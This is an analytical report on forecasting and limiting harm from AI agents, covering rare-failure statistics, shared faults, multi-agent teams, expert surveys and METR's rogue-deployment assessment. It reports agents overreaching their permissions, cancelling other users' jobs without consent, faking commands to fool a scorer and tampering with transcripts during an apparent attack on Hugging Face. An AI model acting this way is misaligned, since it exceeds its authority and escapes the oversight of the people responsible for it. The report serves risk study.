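If defenders speed up as much as the agents they oversee, the total damage stays the same, because an agent that does damage ten times faster is stopped in a tenth of the time. But human decisions tend to be the bottleneck. Suppose a firm needs an hour to stop an agent that damages 10 records a second. Software takes 50 minutes of that hour, and human decisions take 10. If the agent and the software both become ten times faster, the response takes 15 minutes and the damage rises from 36,000 records to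 90,000. To keep it at 36,000, the firm would have to respond within six minutes, but the human decisions alone take 10.

The firm could let software stop agents without human approval. This is usually safer than letting software make repairs unsupervised, because a mistaken pause typically loses some work, while a mistaken repair can spread the fault, as it did at Knight. A mistaken pause is more harmful when the agents run something people urgently depend on, such as a hospital system.

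Nagaraj and Lee are pessimistic about relying on fast detection against attackers. In their model of an arms race, defenders have to keep improving their detection as attackers become more capable, but an action the firm has made impossible stays impossible. In practice, agents have sometimes regained access by finding credentials. Their argument is still a reason to use automated defence mainly for harm a firm can undo, and to remove permissions or add delays where it can't.

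## How does the number of agents change the risk?

Adding agents increases the number of runs, so failures too rare to appear in testing begin to happen in use. Agents that share a model can also fail at the same time, and agents that work together can cause harm that none of them would cause alone.

### From test runs to mass use

If a developer tests an agent in 3,000 independent runs and sees no failures, the developer can rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one in 1,000. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^3,000, which falls to 5% when p is about one in 1,000. More generally, after n runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

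| True failure rate | Chance that 3,000 test runs show no failure | Average failures in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 1 |

The developer would need three million runs without a failure to lower the limit to one in a million. In the records example, a run is one agent's day of 100 changes, and about one run in 10,000 fails. A firm that tested 3,000 runs would probably see no failures, then have an average of 36.5 in its first year.

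Small tests also make it hard to compare models' failure rates. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a model that passes such a test both before and after extra training. The testers learn that failures are rare in both versions, but not whether the training made them rarer.

The rule of three applies only if the runs are independent and resemble real use. In AuthorizationBench, agents tended to overreach repeatedly on the same tasks. If the 3,000 runs are 100 attempts at each of 30 tasks, the developer has sampled only 30 tasks, and nearly 10% of real tasks could still cause failures.

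At the largest scale, even tiny failure rates matter. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) considers a scenario in which more than a billion people run agents continuously. If a billion people each ran one task a day, a one-in-a-billion failure would happen about once a day. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) expect events that developers never saw in testing to become prominent in use.

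### Forecasting failures that testing never produced

A language model's output varies between attempts, so a query that received a safe answer may have had a small chance of receiving a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this chance the query's elicitation probability. The paper estimates it for each test query, measures how the highest values grow as the number of queries increases, and extrapolates that growth to larger numbers of queries.

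In this invented example, a developer has tested 1,000 queries and extrapolates to 100,000:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The first two probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, and the forecast continues that pattern. To do this with real data, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, gives reasons to expect a roughly straight line.

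The main test used queries designed to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

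In a second test, closer to the concerns about agents, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as gaining power or avoiding a shutdown. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that set the model's role. They then forecast how often prompts in a larger set would make the model favour the misaligned option, using only samples in which none had. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 11, compared with about 12,600 for a simpler statistical method. The test measured only which answers the model chose, and a model may behave differently when it carries out actions over a long run with real tools.

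The method also assumes that future queries come from the same mix as the test queries. If the test misses a rare, dangerous kind of query, the forecast can be too low, as Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. Their forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

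Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. They tested this on an agent that had to reach a goal in a simple simulated world while avoiding rare traps. The training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for better performance helped about as much. They believe this is the first use of the forecasting method beyond language models' outputs, though the agent's world is far simpler than a company's computer systems.

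### Replaying real work with a new model

To address the problem of unrepresentative tests, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply, and had a new model write a replacement. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would give bad replies after release.

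For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction of the change right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was for using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which Williams and colleagues forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2. Across all 20 categories, their GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

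OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) extends the method to agents. The company used 120,000 records of its employees' GPT-5.4 coding agents to simulate how agents running on GPT-5.5 would behave. Another model imitated the agents' tools, so no command touched a live system. The simulations became realistic enough that a model did little better than chance at distinguishing them from real runs. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's work with the same model, the rates of misbehaviour roughly matched the real ones. This supports the realism of the simulation but does not test a forecast for a new model.

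OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The records example has one harmful sequence per million changes, so the method would miss it if each change took one message.

Researchers can study rare failures by altering the system so that it fails more often in tests, then correcting the estimate for the increase. This technique is called importance sampling. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, the estimate can collapse if the altered system seldom fails in the ways that matter for the original.

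### When agents share a fault

All these methods estimate how often failures happen, but an analyst also needs to know whether agents fail separately or together. The 36.5 failures a year in the records example could be isolated, or they could be the yearly average from a common fault that makes all 1,000 agents fail at once every 27.4 years or so.

| | Isolated failures | Common fault |
|---|---|---|
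| Average number of agent failures per year | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Chance of a year without any failure | Almost zero | 96% |
| Loss per incident, 100 records per agent | $1,000 | $1 million |
| Average loss per year, 100 records per agent | $36,500 | $36,500 |

The average loss is the same, but the largest loss is a thousand times greater, and greater still if the agents have full access and keep going. At 10 records a second, one agent would take 28 hours to damage the whole database. At the same rate each, 1,000 agents would take 100 seconds, so even a five-minute response would be too late to save any of it.

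Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this point. In their model, each agent's harm has a part specific to that agent and a part from a shared fault. As the number of agents grows, the agent-specific parts average out, but the shared part does not.

In one of their examples, a shared fault occurs in 3% of episodes and causes a loss of 1 unit per agent, while the agents' separate failures add an average loss of 0.15 units per agent. The average loss per agent is therefore 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18 units. The shared fault is present in three fifths of the worst 5% of episodes, so with very many agents, the average loss per agent in those episodes is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75 units. Adding more agents does not lower it further.

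In their dollar example, a single agent needs a reserve of $2,245 to cover all but the worst 1% of cases. The reserve falls to $153 per agent with 256 independent agents, but only to $782 per agent when all 256 run on the same model. Pooling still helps in that case because the agents' separate failures average out.

These numbers are illustrative, and the size of the gap depends on how much of the risk the agents share. The proof shows only that any shared part will remain. Nagaraj and Lee don't measure how often one flaw would make many real agents fail together.

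Some experimental evidence suggests that agents on the same model react alike. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents and people chose between roads after receiving the same warning about what other drivers would do. The agents tended to avoid the less crowded road, even when their earlier experiences differed, while people tended to take it. In one set of mixed groups, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44.

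### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

A single fault in ordinary software has already crashed a very large number of computers. CrowdStrike, a computer security company, sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. The file used 21 inputs, but the program that read it supplied only 20, and the computers crashed when the program looked for the missing one.

Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems. The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

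CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but technicians had to repair many of the others by hand. The company had released earlier files of the same type without trouble because none had made the program look for the missing input. Its customers therefore had a clean record to rely on before their computers failed at the same time.

AI agents might fail less uniformly than the computers in the CrowdStrike outage. The CrowdStrike file had the same effect on almost every computer that loaded it, whereas a model's output varies, so a flawed model might cause only some agents to fail at a given moment. But a faulty agent, unlike a crashed computer, may keep deleting records or sending messages, and the damage would then grow until someone stopped it.

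### How trouble spreads between agents

A fault doesn't have to strike every agent directly. One agent can pass it on through shared files, stolen credentials or persuasive messages. Nagaraj and Lee describe this with a branching ratio, β, the average number of other agents that each compromised agent compromises. If β is below 1, the outbreak dies out. With β at 0.8, for example, one compromised agent leads to about five in total. Above 1, an outbreak can reach a large share S of the agents, where

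S = 1 − e^(−βS)

At β = 1.2 this share is 31%, and at β = 2 it is 80%. Dividing the agents into four isolated groups would cut the 80% to 20% if the outbreak started in only one group.

Messages between agents can undermine this protection. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that software flaws alone give a β of 0.8, which looks safe, but each compromised agent also persuades an average of 0.4 others to join in. If the persuaded agents also spread the problem through both flaws and messages, the total is 1.2 and a large outbreak becomes possible. OpenAI's agents did influence one another during the Hugging Face attack, so an analyst should at least check which agents can message which others, as well as which share an account.

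### Teams in which nobody takes responsibility

Agents can also do harm together without any attack or persuasion. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single coding agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The single agent and the team each had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

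The agents were instructed to produce a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. They could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, and treating just 27 patients brought the average cost to $1,445.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, which meant missing about 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only about one point for Sonnet 4.6. In another task, agents built a news recommender and had to trade popularity against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A forecaster therefore can't infer a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or even from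 the same team's results on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder finished its own part, and often none took responsibility for the safety of the whole program. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice the missed patients, and to fix the problem once they noticed it. These behaviours together statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. They accounted for much less in the recommender task, where the link was consistent for only one of the five models.

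Changing the team's structure gives better evidence of the cause. When the manager put one coder in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change any file, the sepsis score rose by an average of 26 points, enough to close the gap. Adding a written safety specification increased the gain to 32 points.

A lower score was not necessarily a mistake, since a program that treats fewer patients also costs less. Srinivasan and colleagues take the single agent's choice as their standard. But a firm that approved an agent because of that choice would get a quite different choice from a team of agents.

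### Agents that serve different people

In that experiment the agents worked for one employer. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different users and draw on the same resource. It compared a single coordinator serving all users with a team of agents, one for each user, across 77 scenarios in four settings.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they could not. Larger groups often stalled. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in groups of 4 to 10% in groups of 16.

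Agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with this interference usually scored higher, so an analyst who measured only the group's total output would count the interference as an improvement.

In another setting, agents arranged group meals and trips in which one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did. Other agents' messages often arrived too late. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in at least 94% of cases, but had it available when ordering in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed episodes with software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73% of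 reruns with the block and in 46% without it.

Separate agents were not always worse than a single coordinator. In a clinic where agents booked urgent appointments, better instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. The coordinator also needs access on behalf of every user, so a single failure could affect all of them, a risk these scores do not measure.

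Most of the losses in these experiments were missed appointments, unfinished jobs and ignored requests. The experiments are good evidence that groups of agents can perform badly for reasons that single-agent tests miss, but they do not show how often serious damage would occur.

### When do different models help?

A firm could divide its work between two models instead of depending on one. Suppose 500 of its agents run on each, and each model has its own common fault every 27 years. The firm then has a common fault about every 14 years, and each fault affects 500 agents instead of 1,000. Whether this helps depends on what the agents can access.

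| Arrangement | Time between common faults | Loss each time | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, full access | 27 years | $10 million | $365,000 |
| Two models, full access | 14 years | $10 million | $730,000 |
| Two models, each limited to half the database | 14 years | $5 million | $365,000 |
| One model, 100 records per agent | 27 years | $1 million | $36,500 |
| Two models, 100 records per agent | 14 years | $500,000 | $36,500 |

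If every agent has access to the whole database, using a second model doubles the expected loss, because either group of 500 agents can damage all of it in 200 seconds. If permissions limit each group to its own half, using two models halves the largest loss and leaves the expected loss unchanged.

The table assumes that the two models' faults are independent. That assumption is plausible for a bad update from one developer, just as the CrowdStrike file did not affect Mac or Linux computers. It is less plausible for a tempting shortcut or a misleading instruction, since all four models in AuthorizationBench overreached. Nagaraj and Lee expect software attacks to transfer poorly between different systems, but see no reason to assume the same about persuasive messages. Using different models also does not protect against a fault in a tool, password store or set of instructions that all the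 agents use.

Even agents with nothing in common could fail together if they followed one another more closely under stress. Nagaraj and Lee prove that this behavior alone would create a shared risk. They leave it to experiments to determine whether real agents behave this way.

Sometimes a small difference between agents on the same model is enough to help them complete more jobs as a group. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that had to spread their requests across options to complete up to eight jobs. Giving each agent a different number raised the average from 6.0 completed jobs to 7.25 with the Sol model and from 5.0 to 7.25 with Gemini. Giving every agent the same number did not have this effect. Different numbers did not help with Haiku, because its agents kept choosing the same option.

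A firm can also limit the damage from a faulty update by releasing it in stages. If it gives a new model version to 10 agents first, and each can reach only 100 records, a fault that appears immediately costs at most $10,000 instead of $1 million. CrowdStrike moved to staged releases after its failure. Staging doesn't help against a fault that stays hidden until every agent has the update.

### When do agents that check one another help?

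Suppose a checking agent misses 10% of ordinary failures. If its misses are independent of the first agent's mistakes, one checker cuts the failure rate by 90%, and two cut it by 99%. Now suppose a fifth of the failures come from a blind spot in the model that all three agents share. One checker then misses 28% of failures, and two miss about 21%. Adding more checkers on the same model never brings the figure below 20%. A checker on a different model could catch some of the remaining failures, as could an ordinary program that counts how many records have changed.

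Detecting an error also doesn't help unless an agent acts on it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed runs contained evidence of the error before the failure. In 88% of those runs, or nearly two thirds of all failed runs, no agent acted on the evidence.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried pairing each coder with a reviewer, having the coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also told reviewers to look specifically for safety problems. None of these measures, nor a group chat, reliably made the teams as safe as the single agent. Because every team used only one Claude model, the experiment cannot show whether reviewers on a different model would have done better.

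The safety lead was much more effective than the reviewers, although it ran on the same model as the other coders. It was responsible for the finished system and could fix a problem anywhere in it, while each reviewer examined one piece of work at a time. This suggests that a firm should give at least one checker a view of the whole task and the authority to stop or correct it. The checker's permissions should still be limited, because the ability to change every record would also let it damage any of them.

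## What do forecasters expect, and how well have they done?

Tests can estimate how often agents make common mistakes, but they are little help with disasters that have never happened, so researchers mostly ask people how probable those are. Two large surveys, from late 2025 and mid-2026, produced answers that look incompatible. Hardly any of the forecasts can be scored yet. The best check so far is an unplanned comparison between METR's early 2026 assessment of the risk from agents inside AI companies and the attack on Hugging Face four months later.

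### The expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with unusually accurate forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of LEAP's ninth wave of questions, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and ended a month before the attack.

For one question, forecasters estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035.

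Multiplying these figures gives probabilities of about 15% by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25) and 31% by 2035 for the experts, and about 17% and 35% for the superforecasters. These are approximations, because the product of two medians may not match any forecaster's own answer.

The implied timing is close to what a constant risk of just under 4% a year would produce, which is 20% by the end of 2031 and 31% by the end of 2035. This is odd if AI use is going to grow quickly, because the yearly risk would then stay flat only if AI systems became safer about as fast as they spread. The panel may not have considered how the yearly risk would change over time.

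The threshold's death and damage conditions are also very unequal. The Forecasting Research Institute's later *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion in damage, or $2.2 million a death. At that rate, 50 deaths correspond to $110 million, about a thousandth of the panel's financial threshold. One airliner crash could kill 50 people, but reaching the financial threshold would take a disaster on the scale of a major hurricane, so the 62% is mostly a forecast about deaths.

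Forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Agents could be involved in any of these, but the survey did not separate them from other AI systems, such as self-driving cars or chatbots that help criminals.

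The panel gave much lower probabilities for a global catastrophe, which the survey defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Experts gave an overall probability that AI would cause one, and separate probabilities assuming slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030.

| Catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Overall | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
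| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The institute describes the risk as roughly five times higher in the rapid scenario, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 it is more than twelve times higher. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and prompt governments to act.

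### The Delphi study

*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the results of a survey of 272 AI experts that researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland ran in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The survey had three rounds.

The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. For each risk, they divided the probability across five levels of severity over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant harm such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democratic norms. Assuming no new AI-specific safeguards, the panel gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030.

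Four categories in the study come close to covering the risk from agents, though none covers it exactly. The experts also estimated each of the four for a world in which governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | about 17% | 9% |
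| Developers racing one another | 16.6% | 7% |

The third row is the closest to overreach, but it also includes AI that seeks power. A separate category, multi-agent risks, covers collusion and cascading failures between agents. The experts put all 24 risks above 5% even with the pragmatic safeguards.

According to the study's website, a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable under most established risk-governance frameworks. That would be a strong argument for regulation if the 10% estimate were reliable.

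### Why the two surveys disagree

Measured in deaths and dollars, the Delphi study's threshold is harder to reach than LEAP's. The financial limit is $100 billion in both, but the Delphi study's death threshold is 1 million rather than 50, so any single AI-driven event that passed its threshold would also pass LEAP's. Yet the Delphi experts gave just one risk a 21.5% chance by 2030, while LEAP's medians imply about 15% by 2031 for AI-driven events of every kind. On the severity scale published by MIT FutureTech, 1 to 99 casualties is level three out of five, so 50 deaths, enough for a major event in LEAP, would be two levels below catastrophe.

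This is partly because the Delphi scale includes harms that LEAP's question leaves out. An expert who expects AI to help entrench an authoritarian government can rate that as catastrophic even if nobody dies. The scale covers ten areas of harm, including privacy, civil rights and the environment, and an expert can give the top rating for harm in any one of them.

The Delphi question also seems to allow harm that builds up gradually, whereas LEAP asked about an event. For example, the FBI counted nearly $21 billion in reported US cybercrime losses in 2025. Five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion, although no single fraud came close to that amount. Only some of those losses involve AI, but a Delphi expert who expected AI to carry out much of the fraud in future could reasonably have given a high answer.

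The statistics also differ, since LEAP reports medians and the Delphi study reports means. If nine experts say 2% and a tenth says 80%, the median is 2% and the mean is 9.8%. Forecasts of disaster usually include a few very high answers, so the Delphi figures would probably be lower as medians. The Delphi study's main scenario also rules out new safeguards, while LEAP's 62% is a forecast of what will actually happen. Under the Delphi study's pragmatic scenario, the 21.5% falls to 12%.

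The answer format may also have raised the estimates. People who have to divide 100% among several options often drift towards an even split, which would give 20% to catastrophe when there are five levels. This could help explain why every risk got at least 5%, including some that are hard to imagine killing a million people by 2030. The study didn't test for this effect.

A question's wording can enormously change people's estimates of small probabilities. In an earlier Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When the survey asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. LEAP's 0.3% and the Delphi study's 21.5% are therefore less precise than they look.

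The number of risks invites a further mistake. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give a probability of

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

that at least one catastrophe happens. If the risks were fully dependent, so that all 18 happened together or not at all, the probability would be 10%. The truth for this panel must lie above 10%, because at least one catastrophe can't be less likely than the likeliest single risk, at 21.5%. But 85% is no better supported. One AI-designed pathogen could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon, and a race between developers would make several other risks worse. The researchers never asked for the combined probability, and they warn that catastrophes are probably correlated.

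LEAP's figures are the better starting point for forecasting deaths or financial losses, because its question describes an event that someone could later check. The Delphi study is more useful for assessing safeguards, because the same experts judged each risk with and without them. Its ranking of the most severe risks is not very informative, because the top five had average scores between 3.44 and 3.49 on the five-point scale, and the first three were tied.

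### METR's assessment and the July attack

Unlike both surveys, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the agents themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", its term for a group of agents operating on their own without any person's knowledge or approval.

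METR sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter summary of the findings, the agents lacked the strategic judgment and reliability needed to survive a serious investigation. METR expected the robustness of rogue deployments to "increase substantially in the coming months".

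The first part of that judgment held up well. OpenAI's agents began leaving one another notes on 12 May, eight weeks after METR's assessment window closed. By July they were coordinating an attack that nobody had ordered. They had the technical skill, the goal of passing a test gave them enough motive, and a shared software service gave them the opportunity.

However, the July incident may not have been a rogue deployment in METR's exact sense. OpenAI had started the agents and knew they were running, although it didn't know what they were doing. The clearest case would be agents that launched other agents on computers their developer didn't know they were using. The attackers came close to this by running programs from a base on another company's cloud.

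The assessment looks weakest on scale. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a "minimal" rogue deployment, but in July 700 agents attacked another company together, which is hard to call minimal. However, METR had assessed earlier models, and most of the attackers ran on an unreleased one that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate. The July attack therefore doesn't prove that the February agents could have done the same. Still, a reader who expected rogue deployments to stay "small" for the rest of the year would have been badly surprised.

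Agents' ability to make an operation robust remains mostly untested. Hugging Face shut the attackers out two days after they first ran a command on its servers, which fits METR's judgment. OpenAI took a week longer to find out that its agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites sources who said that OpenAI noticed only after somebody had notified the FBI. OpenAI was running the tests without its usual monitors, so the delay is better evidence of weak supervision than of skilful hiding by the agents.

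The agents showed signs of getting better at concealment. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another in the background. The examples looked like small trials and were fairly obvious. The investigators saw no agent succeed in rewriting its records, but their evidence stopped on 13 July. The agents were also trying to fool an automated scorer, and nobody knows how well they would have done if they had tried to fool people.

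METR's prediction that robustness would rise within months is hard to score because it includes no probability, no measure of robustness and no exact deadline. METR could have made it checkable by predicting, for example, a 60% chance that by December 2026 agents in a test at one of the four companies would keep an unauthorised process running for a week while a security team searched for it. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, which would at least allow a comparison.

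The companies' terms may also have softened the report. Any of the four could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information. METR admits leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, but says it stands by its conclusions. The main conclusion was alarming and turned out to be broadly right, so any softening did not hide the danger.

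### Should anyone have seen the attack coming?

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI admitted its involvement, argues that the agents' ability should not have surprised anyone. In earlier tests by the UK's AISI, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had consistently taken over a simulated company network, in attacks that would take human experts several working days. In other tests, models had found unknown flaws in real software and combined several of them.

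This is hindsight, but it relies on test results that came before the attack. Those results were evidence only of what agents could do if they tried. AISI had also publicised a case in which a model was given an impossible cybersecurity task by mistake and tried to get into the testing infrastructure. That case was better evidence of what agents would do, and the July attack followed the same pattern on a larger scale. A forecaster who knew of the case, and knew that OpenAI was giving hundreds of impossible tasks to agents with a shared service, could have predicted something like the attack, though probably not its size.

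Cotra's account shows that the details of the incident were hard to guess even afterwards. Cotra, one of the outside investigators, had read OpenAI's first statement before starting work but still expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. Cotra thought the reports of agents leaving notes were probably garbled, and assumed the agents were trying to get the answers to their tasks. Cotra also did not expect agents to sacrifice their own chances for the group or to tamper with their transcripts. All five expectations were wrong, and four of them made the incident look less serious than it was.

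Capability tests therefore deserve a good deal of weight in forecasting whether agents can do some kind of damage, but much less in forecasting how often it will happen, how many agents will take part, or why.

### Extending the count of past incidents

Forecasters can also extend a trend. A statistical model fitted to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, projects that the number recorded each year will be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030, or growth of roughly 43% to 62% a year. The database had 233 incidents for 2024.

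The model assumes that the expected number of incidents grows by a constant factor each year, with the growth rate changing in 2021, and it gives recent years more weight. Its developers tested it by predicting 2022 to 2024 using only earlier data. It did not always beat a simple average of recent years, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged. A model that assumes growth will naturally do well in such a year. Three years also provide little evidence, and the developers chose 2021 as the turning point after seeing that counts had risen from then on.

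A larger problem is that the total depends partly on how much time one person has, because that person compiled about half of the reports in the database. MIT, which runs a tracker that sorts AI incidents by type and severity, warns that reporting is voluntary and that trends are only indicative. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) also notes that the language models that sort the incidents sometimes invent details, and that their ratings tend to cluster.

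New reporting laws could raise the number of recorded incidents even if agents became safer, and more use would raise it too. If recorded incidents rose sixfold by 2030 while agent runs rose a hundredfold, each run would be about 94% less likely to produce a recorded incident.

The method also treats incidents as independent, but agents' failures often share a cause. Anthropic found four cases in its transcripts in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems, all during tests built by the same partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty configuration had connected it to the internet. The method would count four separate incidents, although they resulted from essentially one mistake.

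This makes the total harder to predict. If 1,000 independent incidents are expected in a year, the actual number will usually fall within about 6% of that. If the incidents come in batches of ten, with one cause per batch, that margin grows to about 20%. The model's makers adjusted its ranges to fit its past errors, which should capture some of this clustering, but not a common fault larger than any in the record.

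This type of forecast can help a regulator decide how many staff it needs to read reports. It contains almost no information about the worst losses, because a false tip to the police and a wrecked power grid would each add one to the total.

### What longer tasks do to old estimates

Agents have changed a great deal even since the Delphi study. METR tracks their progress with the 50% time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model itself works on them.

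In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The paper estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold each year.

The accuracy of trend forecasts for this measure depended on which trend the forecaster chose. Before 2024, horizons grew about threefold a year. At that pace, a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would have reached about six hours by November 2026. At the faster pace of more recent models, doubling every four months, it would have reached 32 hours, close to the 27 observed. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks in between.

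If the current pace applied throughout, the horizon has grown by these amounts since each of the earlier estimates:

| Estimate | Growth in time horizon by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Delphi study, late 2025 | About 10 times |
| METR's assessment, to mid-March 2026 | About 5 times |
| LEAP's ninth wave, to early June 2026 | About 3 times |

This growth makes METR's assessment more outdated than the two surveys. The assessment described agents that existed at the time, so it becomes outdated as agents improve. The surveys were about the future, and their participants presumably expected some progress, so the growth is a reason to change their forecasts only if it was faster than they expected.

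There are signs that progress was faster, at least in software. In an earlier wave of LEAP, the "slow progress" scenario for 2030 included AI that could handle about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Critics said this was too ambitious to be called slow. Models now complete half of much longer tasks in METR's tests, four years early. However, METR's tasks are tidier than a freelancer's, and the scenario also included household robots that could make coffee. An analyst should now give little weight to the panel's forecast for slow progress, which is a 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and more weight to its forecasts for faster progress.

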